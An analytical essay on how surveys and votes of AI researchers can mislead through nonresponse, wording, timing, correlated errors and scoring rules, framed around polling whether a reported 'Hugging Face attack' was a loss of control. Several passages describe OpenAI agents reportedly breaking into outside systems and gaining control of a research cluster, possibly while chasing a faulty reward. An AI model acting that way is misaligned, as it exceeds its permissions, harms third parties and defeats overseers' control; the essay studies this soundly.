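The 53 respondents were spread thinly over the 105 areas because each person rated only the subjects they knew. The top-ranked area, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two averages to get the score, here 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one more person had rated the area's importance at 3 out of 5, its score would have fallen to about 19.1 and it would have dropped to a tie for fourth.

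The survey asked people to rate only what they knew, so many may have rated their own line of work. O'Brien and colleagues could not test for this because the survey was anonymous. They describe their results as directional and are considering paying participants next time to attract more people.

### The dispute over ESPAI's respondents

Of these surveys, ESPAI has tried most thoroughly to deal with nonresponse. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. After 1,607 messages failed to arrive, 18,459 people remained, of whom 2,778 (15%) answered.

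To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so the team then offered $50 to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes. People also received an advance notice and at least four reminders. The invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's level of worry would not affect whether they took part.

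The survey's median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster made headlines. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers said the survey was biased toward alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions but declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it. The article also noted that AI Impacts receives money from funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about extinction risk from AI.

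Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, received an invitation and ignored it, as she usually does when strangers ask her to do more work. She suspected that more junior people were more likely to respond because they get less email. She also criticized the list for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Mitchell's guess about seniority has some support. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But citation count had no significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI, so the shortage of senior researchers may not have changed that result much.

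People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of each group. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction, so AI Impacts argues that correcting for this gap would make the results more alarming.

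Dietterich's refusal is harder to dismiss, because he declined over his opinion of the subject. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A rough test of how much the people who left could matter is to assume that all 492 would have given less than 10%. Those figures would then fall to between 32% and 43%, and the field would still look worried. However, this test doesn't cover the more than 15,000 other people who never opened the survey.

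AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as the headline figure. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they feel strongly about it, so this is good evidence that people with strong worries about AI did not produce that figure.

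It is weaker evidence about people who think the subject is silly. They may also have given the subject little thought, and if they discarded the invitation, they are missing from this subgroup too. The invitation was vague, which should have limited the problem, although it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers. AI Impacts has little information about why people refuse. In 2024 it gave them a link they could use to explain, and 12 did. Two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

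AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and researchers from the new venues gave similar answers. But all six venues concentrate on technical work, so the comparison can't show what researchers at ethics conferences would have said.

The criticism in Scientific American probably doesn't overturn the finding that many AI researchers take extinction seriously. ESPAI surveys a different group from alignment researchers, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants alignment researchers to settle a dispute. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and AI Impacts treats that as a rough upper limit on the share from the AI safety community. ESPAI's list also leaves out alignment researchers who publish mainly on blogs or work for companies that keep their results private.

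### Going back to the people who refused

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what the people who had not answered their survey thought. One of them was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, who had argued since the 1960s that AI researchers were promising far more than they could deliver. He refused to answer, called the questionnaire biased, and said that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If other skeptics stayed away for the same reason, the survey would have made human-level AI look closer than the field believed it to be.

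To check whether nonrespondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to take part. Three did. Their answers gave no sign that nonrespondents expected human-level AI to arrive later. But three answers can't show much, and they may not represent the other 25 people (89%), who had now ignored several requests.

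A follow-up is informative only if most of the people chosen for it reply, so it makes sense to choose few people and spend heavily on each one. AI Impacts has suggested paying some people much more than $50 and measuring how this affects the answers. For a poll of alignment researchers, an organizer might set aside $15,000 to offer $300 each to 50 people who ignored the first invitation.

Money may not persuade someone who objects to the question itself. Khlaaf, who thinks "loss of human control" is a misleading phrase, might well refuse to vote on whether the Hugging Face attack was an example of it. If everyone who shares her view also refused, the poll would show near-unanimous agreement among the remaining researchers. The organizer could reduce that risk by including "the question rests on a mistake" as an answer and publishing the number of people who refused on those grounds.

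## What is asked, and when

An organizer who hears from the whole field can still get a misleading result by asking the wrong question. AI researchers have given dates almost 70 years apart when asked two questions that seem to describe the same event. Wording matters even more in the dispute over Hugging Face, where the two sides disagree about the words themselves.

### Every task and every occupation

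In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. It told both groups to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption.

The combined forecast from 1,714 people gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. For every occupation, the combined forecast from 774 people reached 50% in 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

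Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first probably leads people to give a later date for automating all occupations.

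The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one sample. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the next survey, from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both dates were earlier than before, but they were still 56 years apart.

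The form of the answer matters too. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the event was within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are some of the medians:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
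|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Someone who thinks the chance will reach 50% in 20 years should also say that the chance within 20 years is 50%. But on the question about tasks, respondents asked for a probability said 30% for 20 years, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. Respondents were randomly split in half between the two forms of the question, so the change in form doubled the estimated wait from 20 years to 40.

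Grace and colleagues made a third estimate that doesn't mention tasks or occupations. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that the 2023 forecast gave for tasks than to the 93 years for occupations. This only modestly supports the earlier date, because the calculation assumes that progress continues at the same pace and that the last part is no harder than the rest.

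Adamczewski prefers to combine the two wordings into a single forecast, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He found that the figure for tasks had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations, and thought that a single headline number would leave less room for picking the more exciting one. But a single date hides how much respondents disagreed. When he looked at the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large group of answers near zero, another near 100%, and few in between. An organizer who tries two wordings should publish both results, and say before the vote which one will decide the question.

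### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect in this literature comes from a 2023 study of existential risk by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median answer to a question about human extinction by 2100 was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in the other, a 750,000-fold difference.

These answers came from members of the public, 912 college graduates whom the Institute had surveyed alongside its superforecasters and specialists. They gave the 5% when asked for a percentage. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the Institute asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after showing them ten examples of known probabilities. These ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in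 30 million.

The comparison changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which caused the difference in answers. Someone choosing a percentage tends to think of whole numbers from 1 to 99, while a list of odds that includes lightning and presidents may prompt answers in the millions. In the discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that introduced the study, readers proposed testing the two separately by showing one group the rare events written as percentages and another group odds with only everyday examples, such as a die roll.

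An employee of the Institute guessed in the same discussion that specialists would be less affected, because most already had an opinion on the subject. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. The specialists' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%. If asking for odds had lowered it by a factor only a thousandth as large as the public's, their estimate would have been divided by 750, to about 1 in 25,000. ESPAI's extinction figures are also percentages and could have the same weakness.

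A poll about a past event largely avoids the problem of estimating a tiny probability, because voters choose between answers instead. The problem returns when an organizer asks how likely the next attack is to kill people.

### LEAP's slowest scenario

The answer options people are given can also influence their responses. Even in the "slow" scenario, the mildest of LEAP's three for 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also produce a song as good as one from a major record label, and plan and book a week-long family vacation. Robots in some homes make coffee and load the dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help.

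Bouchard objected that people would take the lowest scenario as the least that could happen and raise their forecasts accordingly, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Bouchard wanted that scenario to describe something close to stagnation, and later pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users tend to expect fast progress in AI, didn't expect household robots of this kind until mid-2032.

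Murphy replied that a panelist who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose it as the best match, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. He added that the question wasn't meant to capture the extremes, and that some of his colleagues found the scenario questions much less convincing than the rest of the survey. Bouchard answered that sophistication doesn't protect anyone from anchoring, and that nobody can measure the effect of a wording without trying a second one.

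Bouchard is right about the second wording, so the anchoring is still only a suspicion. Murphy said LEAP was running tests on framing and would share the results. One test would be to give a random half of the panel the original three scenarios, and the other half those three plus a fourth in which AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2025. If the panelists are not anchored, only the share choosing "slow" should fall. If the share choosing "rapid" also falls, the original scale was biasing answers upward.

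Even if nobody is anchored, a simpler problem is that the available answers may not separate different views. A panelist who expects stagnation and one who expects dishwashing robots both have to choose "slow", so the result can't show how many hold each view. A poll on Hugging Face would have the same fault if its mildest answer were "a minor loss of control", because Khlaaf would have to choose it or leave the question blank.

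### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Ambiguous wording in a survey causes the organizer some embarrassment, but OpenAI and Microsoft built a contract around an ambiguous term, "AGI". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to commercialize what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". For years the arrangement included a clause that ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

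In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) followed the clause through the companies' public statements. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is clear enough for a mission statement, but a court would have had to decide what share of the work counts as "most", whether to measure it by hours or wages, and how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous". The companies would have had strong financial reasons to favor different answers.

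In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had replaced this with a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but a company could earn $100 billion from a very popular product that nobody would call AGI, and a rival with a far more capable system could lose money. The test was also open to dispute, because it reportedly depended on a system's ability to generate the profits, which somebody would have to judge before the money came in.

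In October 2025 the companies turned to specialists. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The verdict would affect two main things:

- Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period.

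OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to let neither company decide. The companies had also lowered the stakes by agreeing that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, so the panel could no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology altogether.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the panel's members or say how many there would be, who would choose them, what evidence they would see, what definition of AGI they would apply or what share of them would have to agree. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, again without giving either. The announcement indicates that the panel would act only after OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, so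 specialists who thought OpenAI had built AGI without saying so would have had no way to start the process.

Under the revised terms of April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI existed. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge both conclude that the clause is dead.

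The companies could do this because they needed to know only who would be paid, which a date could settle as well as a panel. They didn't need to know whether a system was AGI. Two people who have bet on "loss of control" can likewise agree to bet on something else. But changing the question doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the agents were out of control, or a government that has to decide what to do about it.

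### Polls on whether AGI already exists

The panel in the contract would have had to decide whether AGI existed, a question that pollsters also ask. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of the researchers said it already did, but what that result means depends heavily on how the question defined AGI.

| Source | Standard to meet | Range of work | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans | Most economically valuable work | None stated |
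| Cybernews | At least as good as a well-trained human | A wide range of intellectual tasks | None stated |
| LEAP | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | Five times the cost of human labor |
| ESPAI, tasks | Better than human workers | Every task, including physical ones | Less than the cost of human labor |

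A system might draft contracts, write software and diagnose illnesses as well as a competent professional, but not as well as the top 10% of professionals, and be unable to manage a long project. It would easily pass the Cybernews test but fail LEAP's. A researcher could therefore tell Cybernews that AGI exists and tell LEAP that a majority of its panel won't recognize AGI until 2050, without contradiction. The phrase "a wide range" is also vague, so two people who agree about what a system can do could still disagree about whether it qualifies.

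Some other answers suggest that respondents were using their own definitions. According to Playtech, 19.4% thought that current methods were enough to reach AGI, 26.2% thought they might be, and 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. By arithmetic, 23 people said that AGI already existed and 20 said that current methods were enough to reach it, so at least three people who said AGI existed did not say that current methods were enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey, also takes the answers as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI is.

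A larger survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, addressed a related question and had 475 participants, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. These respondents presumably didn't think that current approaches had already produced it, so less than a quarter could consistently have said in early 2025 that AGI existed. That is close to the share in the Cybernews survey a year and a half later.

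But the AAAI asked about a method of building AGI, not whether anyone had built it, so the two results can't show whether opinion changed. Comparing the three-quarters who doubted scaling with the 52.4% who thought AGI needed a breakthrough can't show this either, because the AI systems, the wording and the respondents all differed between the surveys.

A better poll would show researchers the four standards in the table, without the name "AGI", and ask which of them any existing system meets. If most of the disagreement is about the definition, researchers should agree almost unanimously on each standard. If they still split on LEAP's standard, they disagree about what the systems can do, and someone could try to settle that by testing the systems.

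### When a problem counts as solved

"Solved" causes similar trouble, because researchers don't agree on what a solution would have to do. Metaculus asked *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* The control problem is how people can keep control of an AI system that may be more capable than they are. The median answer from 212 forecasters was 1%.

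The title doesn't define "solved". One researcher might accept a technique that has stopped every current model from escaping its test environment. Another might want evidence that the technique will still work on systems much more intelligent than its inventors, and a third might want a mathematical proof. All three could agree on how good today's techniques are and still give different answers. A forecaster needs resolution criteria that specify which standard applies, and a reader who is told only that the chance is 1% needs to know those criteria too.

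The word "before" makes the answer also depend on when weak AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster thinks that researchers have a 2% chance of solving the problem in any given year. The chance that they solve it first is then 2% if weak AGI is one year away, and about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰) if it is 20 years away. Two people who agree on how hard the control problem is could therefore give very different forecasts. Someone who forecasts 1% might think that the problem is nearly impossible or that there is hardly any time left.

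The mean forecast was 4.5%, so some people gave much higher answers than the median. If nine in ten forecasters had said 1%, for example, the rest would have averaged 36%. Those who gave high forecasts may be unusually optimistic about alignment research, expect weak AGI later than the others do, or accept a weaker kind of solution, but readers can't tell which from one number per person.

Rohin Shah's hypothetical survey had the same weakness, because it relied on the word "unsolved". A better poll would ask alignment researchers what they would be willing to do with a solution, such as let a particular model run unmonitored on a company's network for a month. A researcher who considers the problem solved but would not allow this has a stricter standard for acting on a solution than for using the word "solved".

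### Surveys that close before the news

Even when a question is precise, the answers depend on when it is asked. The think tank IST surveyed 111 people who work on US national security, including former under secretaries and retired military officers, from April 30 to July 15, 2026. The attack took place before the survey closed, but Hugging Face disclosed it just afterward, so the respondents couldn't have known about it.

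*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects comments from the launch of the survey results. Over half of the respondents said that the risk of humans losing control of AI, potentially catastrophically, was at or above the level they considered acceptable. A reader in September could easily take this as a reaction to Hugging Face, so Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who directs IST's work on AI security policy, warned the audience about the dates. She also noted that the survey opened right after Anthropic launched its Claude Mythos model, which could have influenced the answers.

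(The wording deserves a warning too. A person who puts the risk exactly *at* the acceptable level has accepted it, so "at or above" may combine people who are satisfied with people who are alarmed.)

The timing gives IST a useful baseline. If it asked the same question again, it could estimate how much the attack had changed opinions. It would need to ask the same people, because two separate samples of 111 would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. It would also have to account for other events in the meantime.

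News can also arrive in the middle of a survey. LEAP's eighth survey asked about a METR benchmark that measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, in hours of human expert work. When the survey opened on April 20, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Mythos to the benchmark on May 8, three days before the survey closed. People who answered after that could look up a result that earlier respondents had to guess. An organizer who records the date of each answer can at least check whether the late answers differ.

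A slow survey has the opposite fault, because its answers can predate recent events. Portfolio reports that respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 10% in ESPAI's 2024 survey, up from 5% a year earlier. AI Impacts published this result 21 months after the respondents answered, during a run of alarming news about AI. The answers show that many researchers were worried long before the attack on Hugging Face, but not whether the attack made them more worried.

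For a vote on Hugging Face, the organizer should name the documents voters will judge, such as OpenAI's August report and the outside investigators' analysis, and ask voters to confirm they have read them. The result is then a verdict on those documents. If OpenAI publishes more about the agents that gained control of its research cluster the following week, the organizer can hold a second vote and compare the results.

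### Three questions about Hugging Face

The question "Was the Hugging Face attack a loss of control?" combines several questions. A voter has to decide what the agents did, why they did it and how bad it was, and then whether all of that amounts to a loss of control. Two people can vote no for opposite reasons. It would be better to ask about each part separately, in words that Cotra and Khlaaf could both accept.

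The question about what the agents did could be "Did any instruction from OpenAI tell or permit the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems?" Voters could answer yes, no or "the documents don't show". This avoids the ambiguous question of whether the agents followed their instructions. It also tests Khlaaf's early statement that the AI had been given access to do what it did. OpenAI has the complete instructions. If it releases them, they should answer the question, and specialists would be needed only to interpret any unclear parts.

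Asking why the agents broke into an outside system is harder. A badly designed reward can give an agent goals that nobody intended, so "Was it misaligned goals or a faulty reward?" would force many people to choose between two explanations they believe. The organizer could ask for a prediction instead: "If OpenAI ran the same agents on a similar test in which information about the scoring program could not improve their results, what is the chance that at least one in ten of them would still break into an outside system?"

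If the agents were only chasing their score, as Khlaaf's account suggests, the answer should be close to zero. Someone who thinks the agents had acquired broader goals of their own should give a higher number. OpenAI could check these forecasts by running the test inside a simulated network, which it couldn't do for a vote on whether the agents were "rogue", though the answers wouldn't settle what a goal is.

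To rate how serious the attack was, voters could place it on IST's scale from 0 to 5, using the written description of each level. The organizer should remove the scale's title, which Khlaaf would reject, and keep level 0 so that skeptics have a level they can choose. Half the voters could see the levels from 0 upward and half from 5 downward, to check whether the order affects their answers. With 50 people in each half, this would detect only a large effect. The public, rather than these voters, should be polled on whether the test was worth the danger.

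Before the vote, the organizer could send the draft to Cotra and Khlaaf and ask each whether they can answer honestly without first accepting the other's terms. They would probably agree on most of what the agents did, and their disagreement about the cause would then show up as two different probabilities.

People who have already bet on "loss of control" still need a yes-or-no answer. Before the vote, they can agree on a rule, for example that the answer is yes if most voters say OpenAI gave no permission and the median voter puts the attack at Level 3 or higher. The rule would be arbitrary, and a bettor who preferred a Level 2 threshold would have to argue for it before voting started.

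## Whether the answers are honest and independent

Even a clear question can get a false answer from someone who cares about the result. People have little to gain by lying in an ordinary opinion survey, but when a vote on the Hugging Face attack settles a bet or gives a senator an argument, voters can lie to get the outcome they want. Even honest voters will tend to make the same mistakes if they have read the same reports and discussed them with the same colleagues, so the number of votes will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

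### What a voter can gain by lying

Employers and donors already give some alignment researchers a stake in whether AI looks dangerous, and a vote that decides something lets them act on it. An OpenAI researcher on the panel might vote no because state attorneys general are investigating the company. Somebody who has bet on the answer might vote to win the bet. Somebody who wants Congress to pause AI development might vote yes while privately thinking that the agents only followed a bad reward. This last kind of dishonesty is hard to detect because no money changes hands and the voter may regard it as a public service.

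Voters who would profit from a particular result have more reason to vote dishonestly on a small panel. With 21 voters, one vote changes the result only if the other 20 split ten to ten. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 17.6% of the time. A voter who will be $1,000 better off if the panel votes yes gains $176 on average by voting yes instead of no. With 1,001 voters, the same person gains about $25.

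Voters may also adjust their answers to avoid looking foolish. In an online discussion of Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, one person recalled answering an August 2020 survey of researchers working on alignment and long-term strategy. They had felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities, because they worried about making themselves or their community "seem a bit weird". They were giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at only 10%. They gave their real probabilities anyway, and thought the survey was anonymous. But in two conversations with people they expected high numbers to put off, they had noticed themselves giving lower numbers than they usually would.

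Bensinger suspected that many people do the same in public. A researcher sounds like a sober scientist when calling a risk small but worth attention, but like a crank when calling it likely. If so, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed ones. Bensinger's survey was anonymous, and its results were higher than most published estimates. But three earlier anonymous surveys had given notably lower results than his, so embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. Bensinger also acknowledged that his respondents knew he considered the risk high, which may have pushed their estimates up.

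A secret ballot protects researchers from their employers and from embarrassment, but it also hides conflicts of interest. Signed votes, like those of the Kent Clark Center's economists, let readers check whether every OpenAI employee voted no. As a compromise, the organizer could publish each panelist's name, employer and bets on the question, but keep individual votes secret. The organizer could also report the result with and without the panelists who declare a stake, if there are enough of them to keep their votes anonymous.

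### Fifty-nine answers from one summit

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed people who were about to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

- **Risk.** The median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.
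- **Timing.** The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI would be 50% likely. The organizers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.
- **Priorities.** Asked which risks deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more" for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average was +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for spending less.

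A commenter on the published results called the process an echo chamber. The organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them a reading list that included several widely read memos by prominent community members arguing for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. They then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". The commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

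One of the organizers replied that an event about existential risk could fairly select people who worry about it. The organizer accepted that some talks and popular memos had emphasized human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos. But the organizers had soon started to rank the memos by attendees' votes, and attendees had voted heavily for those on human takeover. Many attendees had also thought about these questions long before the event. The organizer believed, without having the full data, that many had probably answered before they opened the memos. The organizer's main impression from the survey was that views varied widely.

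If the organizers still have the date of each response, they could partly check whether the memos influenced the answers by comparing people who responded before the memos were posted with people who responded afterward. Similar support for work on human takeover in both groups would suggest that the memos had little effect.

The range of views is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. If the memos had raised everyone's estimate of the risk by ten percentage points, the answers would have been just as far apart, but the average would have been ten points too high.

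### How many independent votes the 59 are worth

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information remains when errors overlap. Let *n* be the number of voters and *r* the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The effective number of independent votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average tends to vary by chance. If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of *r* between people's errors multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The formula gives the number of independent people whose average would have the same variance.

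With 59 voters and *r* = 0.2, the result is 59/12.6, or about 5. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among the summit's attendees.

| Correlation between errors | 14 voters | 59 voters | 2,778 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 59 | 2,778 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number of voters can't rise above 1/*r*, however many people vote. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five, and replacing 59 voters with 2,778 gains almost nothing. Condorcet's theorem says that the majority of a large group of fairly competent voters is nearly certain to be right, but it assumes that *r* is zero. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 59 independent voters is right about 94% of the time, but the majority of five is right only 68% of the time.

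Adding voters from a different community helps more than adding voters from the same one. If the organizer polls 29 people from each of two communities, and votes have a correlation of 0.2 within each community and none between them, the 58 votes are equivalent to about 9 independent ones. One of the summit's critics listed five clusters of thought outside the event's core, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

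The relevant correlation is between people's errors, not their answers. If all 59 agree because the evidence is clear, they may all be right. An organizer can estimate *r* only from questions with known answers, and so can't use the formula to measure how independent a vote on "loss of control" was. The formula does give organizers a reason to collect votes before people discuss the question. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found crowds perform worse when their members can communicate, presumably because their errors become correlated.

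### Paying for honest answers

Some economists and computer scientists think an organizer should replace the plain vote with a better mechanism. A plain vote gives people no reason to be truthful or think hard. It also collects very little from each person, even though they may know a lot about what their colleagues believe. A better mechanism could reward honesty and use that knowledge to find the right answer when the majority is wrong.

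Paying voters for agreeing with each other is the easiest reward to explain, but it encourages them to guess the popular answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of labeling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. An expert who recognizes the species is more likely to be paid for writing just "lynx", because few others will know the full name. Alignment researchers paid this way would report what they thought the field believed.

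Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent chooses an answer and also estimates what percentage of the group will choose each one. A respondent who chose answer *k* then receives

ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ŷₖ*) + Σ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*), summed over every possible answer *j*.

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of the group that chose *k*, and *ŷₖ* is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them). The respondent's own prediction for answer *j* is *yⱼ*. The part before the plus sign rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The part after it penalizes inaccurate predictions, and is zero for someone who predicts every share exactly.

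Suppose 45% of a large panel call the attack a loss of control, and everyone had predicted 30%. The scores are:

1. For answering yes: ln(0.45/0.30) = +0.41.
2. For answering no: ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.24.
3. For predicting 30% yes and 70% no: 0.45 × ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.55 × ln(0.70/0.55) = −0.05.

A yes voter therefore gets about +0.36 in total and a no voter about −0.29. People don't know these scores when they answer, so they have to guess which answer will be more common than predicted. Someone who thinks the attack was a loss of control takes their own reaction as a small sign that others agree, so they expect more yes votes than a skeptic does. The average prediction includes the skeptics' lower figures, so this person expects the yes vote to exceed it. A skeptic expects the same of the no vote, for the same reason. Each does best by answering honestly, even if they think they are in the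 minority.

This reasoning assumes that the others are honest too. It also assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone would have the same expectations about the group if they set aside their own opinions. The second assumption is doubtful for Cotra and Khlaaf, who probably have very different pictures of the field.

The group also has to be large. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) work through a case with three people who share the same expectations. A person whose true answer is yes can expect a score of −0.45 for saying yes and +0.30 for saying no, even though the other two are honest. The number of people needed depends on what respondents believe before they answer, which the organizer can't see. So nobody could promise a panel of 21 that honest answers would get the best expected score.

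Witkowski and Parkes remove the need for a large group on yes-or-no questions. Their method works with three or more respondents, though it still assumes a common prior. To score Anna's vote, it takes Ben's prediction of the share of yes votes, raises it if Anna voted yes or lowers it if she voted no, and treats the result as a forecast of Carol's vote. For example, if Ben predicted 34% and Anna voted yes, the forecast becomes 68%, and Anna scores higher if Carol also voted yes.

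In a 2017 study by Frank and others, cited in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. But Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind, finds the evidence for them "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend using them. Most are too complicated for respondents to see how their answers affect their pay, so the pay can't motivate them to be honest.

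Lehmann also states the assumption that respondents care only about the reward, not about what the organizer does with the answers. This assumption matters even more for a deciding poll. The voter with $1,000 at stake on a panel of 21 would need to expect at least $176 more for an honest vote than for a dishonest one. The reward needed may be impractically large for someone who thinks the vote could help prevent a catastrophe. And in a small field, voters who know one another can agree on their answers beforehand and still collect the reward.

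### When the surprisingly popular answer wins

Answers to the same two questions can be used to decide the verdict as well as the payments. Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, the winning answer is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. If 45% say yes and the group predicted 30%, yes wins, even though 55% said no.

MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* explains the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. Almost everyone therefore predicts a higher yes vote than the actual one, so the rule selects "no". The rule works because people who know an obscure fact usually realize that most others don't know it.

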